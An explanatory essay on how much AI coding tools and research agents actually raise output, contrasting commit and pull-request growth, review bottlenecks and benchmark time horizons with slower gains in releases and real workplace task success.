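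In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared changes in activity after developers started using AI tools with changes among similar developers. Commits (saved changes to a project) rose by 40% with autocomplete tools, by a cumulative 140% with interactive coding agents and by 180% with autonomous ones. Releases (versions published for others to use) rose by only 30%. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately but total usage did not.

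Demirer, Musolff and Yang explain this by weak links in production, because people still do some of the steps between writing code and releasing it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number measures how easily one input can replace another, and zero would mean not at all. A standard formula with that elasticity is

releases = [w × coding⁻³ + (1 − w) × human work⁻³]^(−1/3)

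where coding and human work both start at 1, and w is the weight on coding. The exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1) / 0.25. As an illustration, setting w to 0.57 makes the formula match the 180% and 30% figures:

| Rise in coding activity | Rise in releases |
|---|---|
| 40% | 16% |
| 140% | 29% |
| 180% | 30% |
| Unlimited | 33% |

A manager who counted only releases would see a plateau just as the coding agents became autonomous. If the steps done by people also became twice as fast, a 180% rise in coding would raise releases by 132% instead of 30%.

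The study provides only limited evidence about cause. Developers chose when to adopt the tools and may have been more likely to do so before a busy project, which would exaggerate the measured effect on coding. Releases can also lag behind the code. The lack of growth in total app usage may have little to do with AI, since people have limited time for apps.

An earlier study, *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), found a much smaller effect on output. It trained a program to recognise AI-written Python functions in more than 30 million commits by 160,000 developers. It estimates that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States but raised quarterly code contributions by only 3.6%. One likely reason is that AI wrote many functions that programmers would otherwise have written themselves. The data were published in January 2026, so they can't cover most of the agents released that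 year.

### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company set its engineers a goal of doubling their productivity with AI within twelve months. Productivity was measured by the number of merged pull requests (sets of code changes accepted into the company's projects) per engineer. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026.

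The company approached its target only in the tenth month. Output barely changed when the officer announced the target. Each developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising with use, doubling after roughly nine months. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase, and the added pull requests were larger than before, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces.

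He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among other developers at the company whose AI use had not changed. This removes stable differences between developers, but the company didn't assign AI use at random. With stricter controls for the calendar month, the gain at observed levels of use was 1.5x instead of 2x. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools, so He and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound rather than an industry average.

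Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 during the study, and many programmers regarded the two Opus models as major advances. But He and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the gain came from each model, partly because the company's logs don't show which model each developer used. If practice with the tools matters this much, a company's gains may grow steadily between releases without jumping when a better model comes out. The gains were also concentrated in newer projects and barely appeared in old ones, so an engineer who maintained old code could reasonably have reported that AI changed very little.

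Meanwhile, each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests. Human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment, and automated review soon covered more of the work than human review did. The share of changes that developers later reversed and the number of fixes after merging both stayed flat, so the company found no obvious rise in faults. A more cautious company might have reached a limit much sooner. If its reviewers can handle 100 changes a week and already receive 90, doubling the number of changes submitted raises finished work by only 11% until the company adds reviewers or reviews less carefully.

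### Hours on tests, minutes at work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) showed how often the company's agents completed tasks for its research staff, grouped by how long each task would have taken a person. From these data, Naam estimated that the agents' 80% time horizon, the length of task they can complete 80% of the time, was roughly 15 minutes between January and July. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the agents succeeded without help only 86% of the time.

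Test results suggested a much longer horizon. Using Epoch's rule of thumb that the horizon doubles with every 5-point gain in ECI, Naam expected GPT-5.6 Sol to succeed 80% of the time on tasks about 4 hours long, and GPT-6 Astra to do the same on tasks about 11 hours long.

Two months later, Naam argued in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that the best-known charts of AI progress are wrong about real work. By then OpenAI had updated its data, and Google had published a similar chart with Gemini 4 Argon. Naam put the 80% horizon at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for unclear requests and faulty tools. The horizons predicted from test scores were about 6 hours for Google and 9 hours for OpenAI, or 41 and 33 times as long.

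### Why the two sets of tasks differ

Naam acknowledged in September that this was not a like-for-like comparison. METR's task lengths are the times a generally skilled programmer would need, and an expert in the relevant field might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume one of its own researchers, this difference could explain up to a factor of ten in each gap. Removing the full factor of ten would leave gaps of about threefold and fourfold. With horizons doubling every four months, these gaps equal seven or eight months of progress, compared with 20 or 21 months for the unadjusted gaps.

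The scoring differs too. METR's tasks have definite outcomes, while OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether its researchers' requests had succeeded and left out unclear cases. A request can also fail because the researcher explained it badly or a tool broke. If one request in ten fails this way, the agent has to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than one in five fails this way, even a perfect agent has no 80% horizon. Naam's adjustment is meant to correct for this, and he says the uncertainty doesn't change his overall conclusions much.

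But workplace tasks often depend on other tasks and other people, their goals can change along the way, and people may disagree about whether the result is good, as Lee (2026) points out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. A test that leaves out these complications can measure a real improvement and still overstate how much work someone can hand over to an AI.

### Is the gap growing?

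If the gap between real work and the tests is constant, real work lags behind but improves at the same rate. For example, if the horizon on real tasks is always one thirtieth as long as the horizon on test tasks, both double at the same time. Naam claims that the gap is growing, citing OpenAI's 80% horizon, which grew far more slowly from June to October than the charts predicted. Google's data cover only one period, so they can't show whether the gap is growing.

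OpenAI's November update to *Research acceleration* gives enough figures for a rough check. From March to October, the success rate without help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Drawing a logistic curve through the two rates for each month, with the tasks placed at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives these horizons:

| Success rate | March | October | Growth |
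|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 2.6x |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3x |

According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. If the horizon doubles with every 5 points, it should have grown 3.8x in those seven months. By this rough calculation, there is a gap in growth as well as in level, and the gap is much larger at 80% than at 50%. The 80% figures are less certain because they require extending the curve to tasks far shorter than two hours, but they agree with Naam's finding of slow growth.

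The 80% horizon grew less because, according to the curve, agents improved less on short tasks than on long ones. Unclear requests and broken tools may explain part of this. A better model can't always fix them, and even a few failures of this kind make an 80% success rate hard to reach.

According to the same Russian report, OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate as the agents improved. Agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor training runs but only 25% of requests to write code for running and serving models. If requests were split evenly between the two kinds, the overall success rate would be 52%. If coding requests then rose to three quarters of the total, the rate would fall to 38.5% even though the agents hadn't changed. OpenAI could measure this effect by having its October agents attempt a fixed sample of the March requests.

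### What METR and the forecasters say

METR's position is closer to Naam's than the title of his essay suggests. In 2025, METR wrote that models were clearly improving fast in some sense, but that it was unclear how this related to real-world impact. In November 2026, it published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The full title adds that those capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

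METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results support Naam's point about messy work, but one round of testing can't show whether judgement is improving slowly or just starting from a lower level.

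Forecasters have used METR's series heavily. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, as calling the series "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Naam grants that the group had warned that benchmark times might differ from real-world times. But the group updated its forecast in November 2026, and Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* counts this among several moves towards shorter timelines after METR's report on Anthropic.

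That report was about how fast a company improves its models while people supervise the agents, whereas Naam's horizons describe what agents do alone. Both can be right, because an unreliable agent can still save a lot of time. If a task takes a person T minutes, the agent succeeds with probability p, and checking its work takes c minutes, the average saving is

p × T − c

This assumes that the person starts again after a failure. If a three-hour task took an hour to check, delegating it would have lost a researcher 19 minutes on average at OpenAI's March success rate of 23%, and saved 23 minutes at October's 46%. If checking took 15 minutes, the average saving would have risen from 26 to 68 minutes. If it took 90 minutes, delegating would have wasted time in both months. Depending on how long checking takes, one person could therefore see a large improvement while another, using the same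 agents on tasks of the same length, still had no reason to use them.

Checking can take a long time. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that need substantial correction. OpenAI's researchers still value the agents highly. In a survey of 101 staff, the median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's compute to keep the agents for three months. When a separate question asked about headcount instead, the median was 40%. Both questions were hypothetical, and people who build AI may value it more than other workers do.

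### Profits, usage and revenue

In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania uses Naam's chart to argue against forecasts based on benchmarks. He writes that people who think AI is a normal technology prefer market indicators, but these measure what models can do even less directly.

The AI100 panel judged that AI is not yet earning back what it costs, partly because its effects had not shown up in companies' returns. But returns can lag behind use. The company that He and colleagues studied took ten months to double its output, even under unusually favourable conditions. Competition may also force companies to pass their savings on to customers, so AI could lower costs without raising profits. A company can therefore fail to profit from a model that is improving quickly.

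Usage and revenue are rising fast, but they are equally poor measures of model progress. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used just over $600 of agent time a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October. Usage rose because researchers gave the agents more work and ran more of them at once, not because the agents became four times as capable. The combined revenue of frontier AI companies has also grown several-fold a year, but if a company doubles its customers and each customer uses twice as much at the same price, its revenue quadruples without any change to the model.

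A company could test this on its own past work by giving the same set of finished jobs to each new model and recording how long people spend checking and repairing the results. If that time falls but the company isn't releasing more products than before, the bottleneck is probably elsewhere in the company. If the time stays the same for several generations of models, the company has found a real plateau on its own kind of work, even if benchmark scores are rising.
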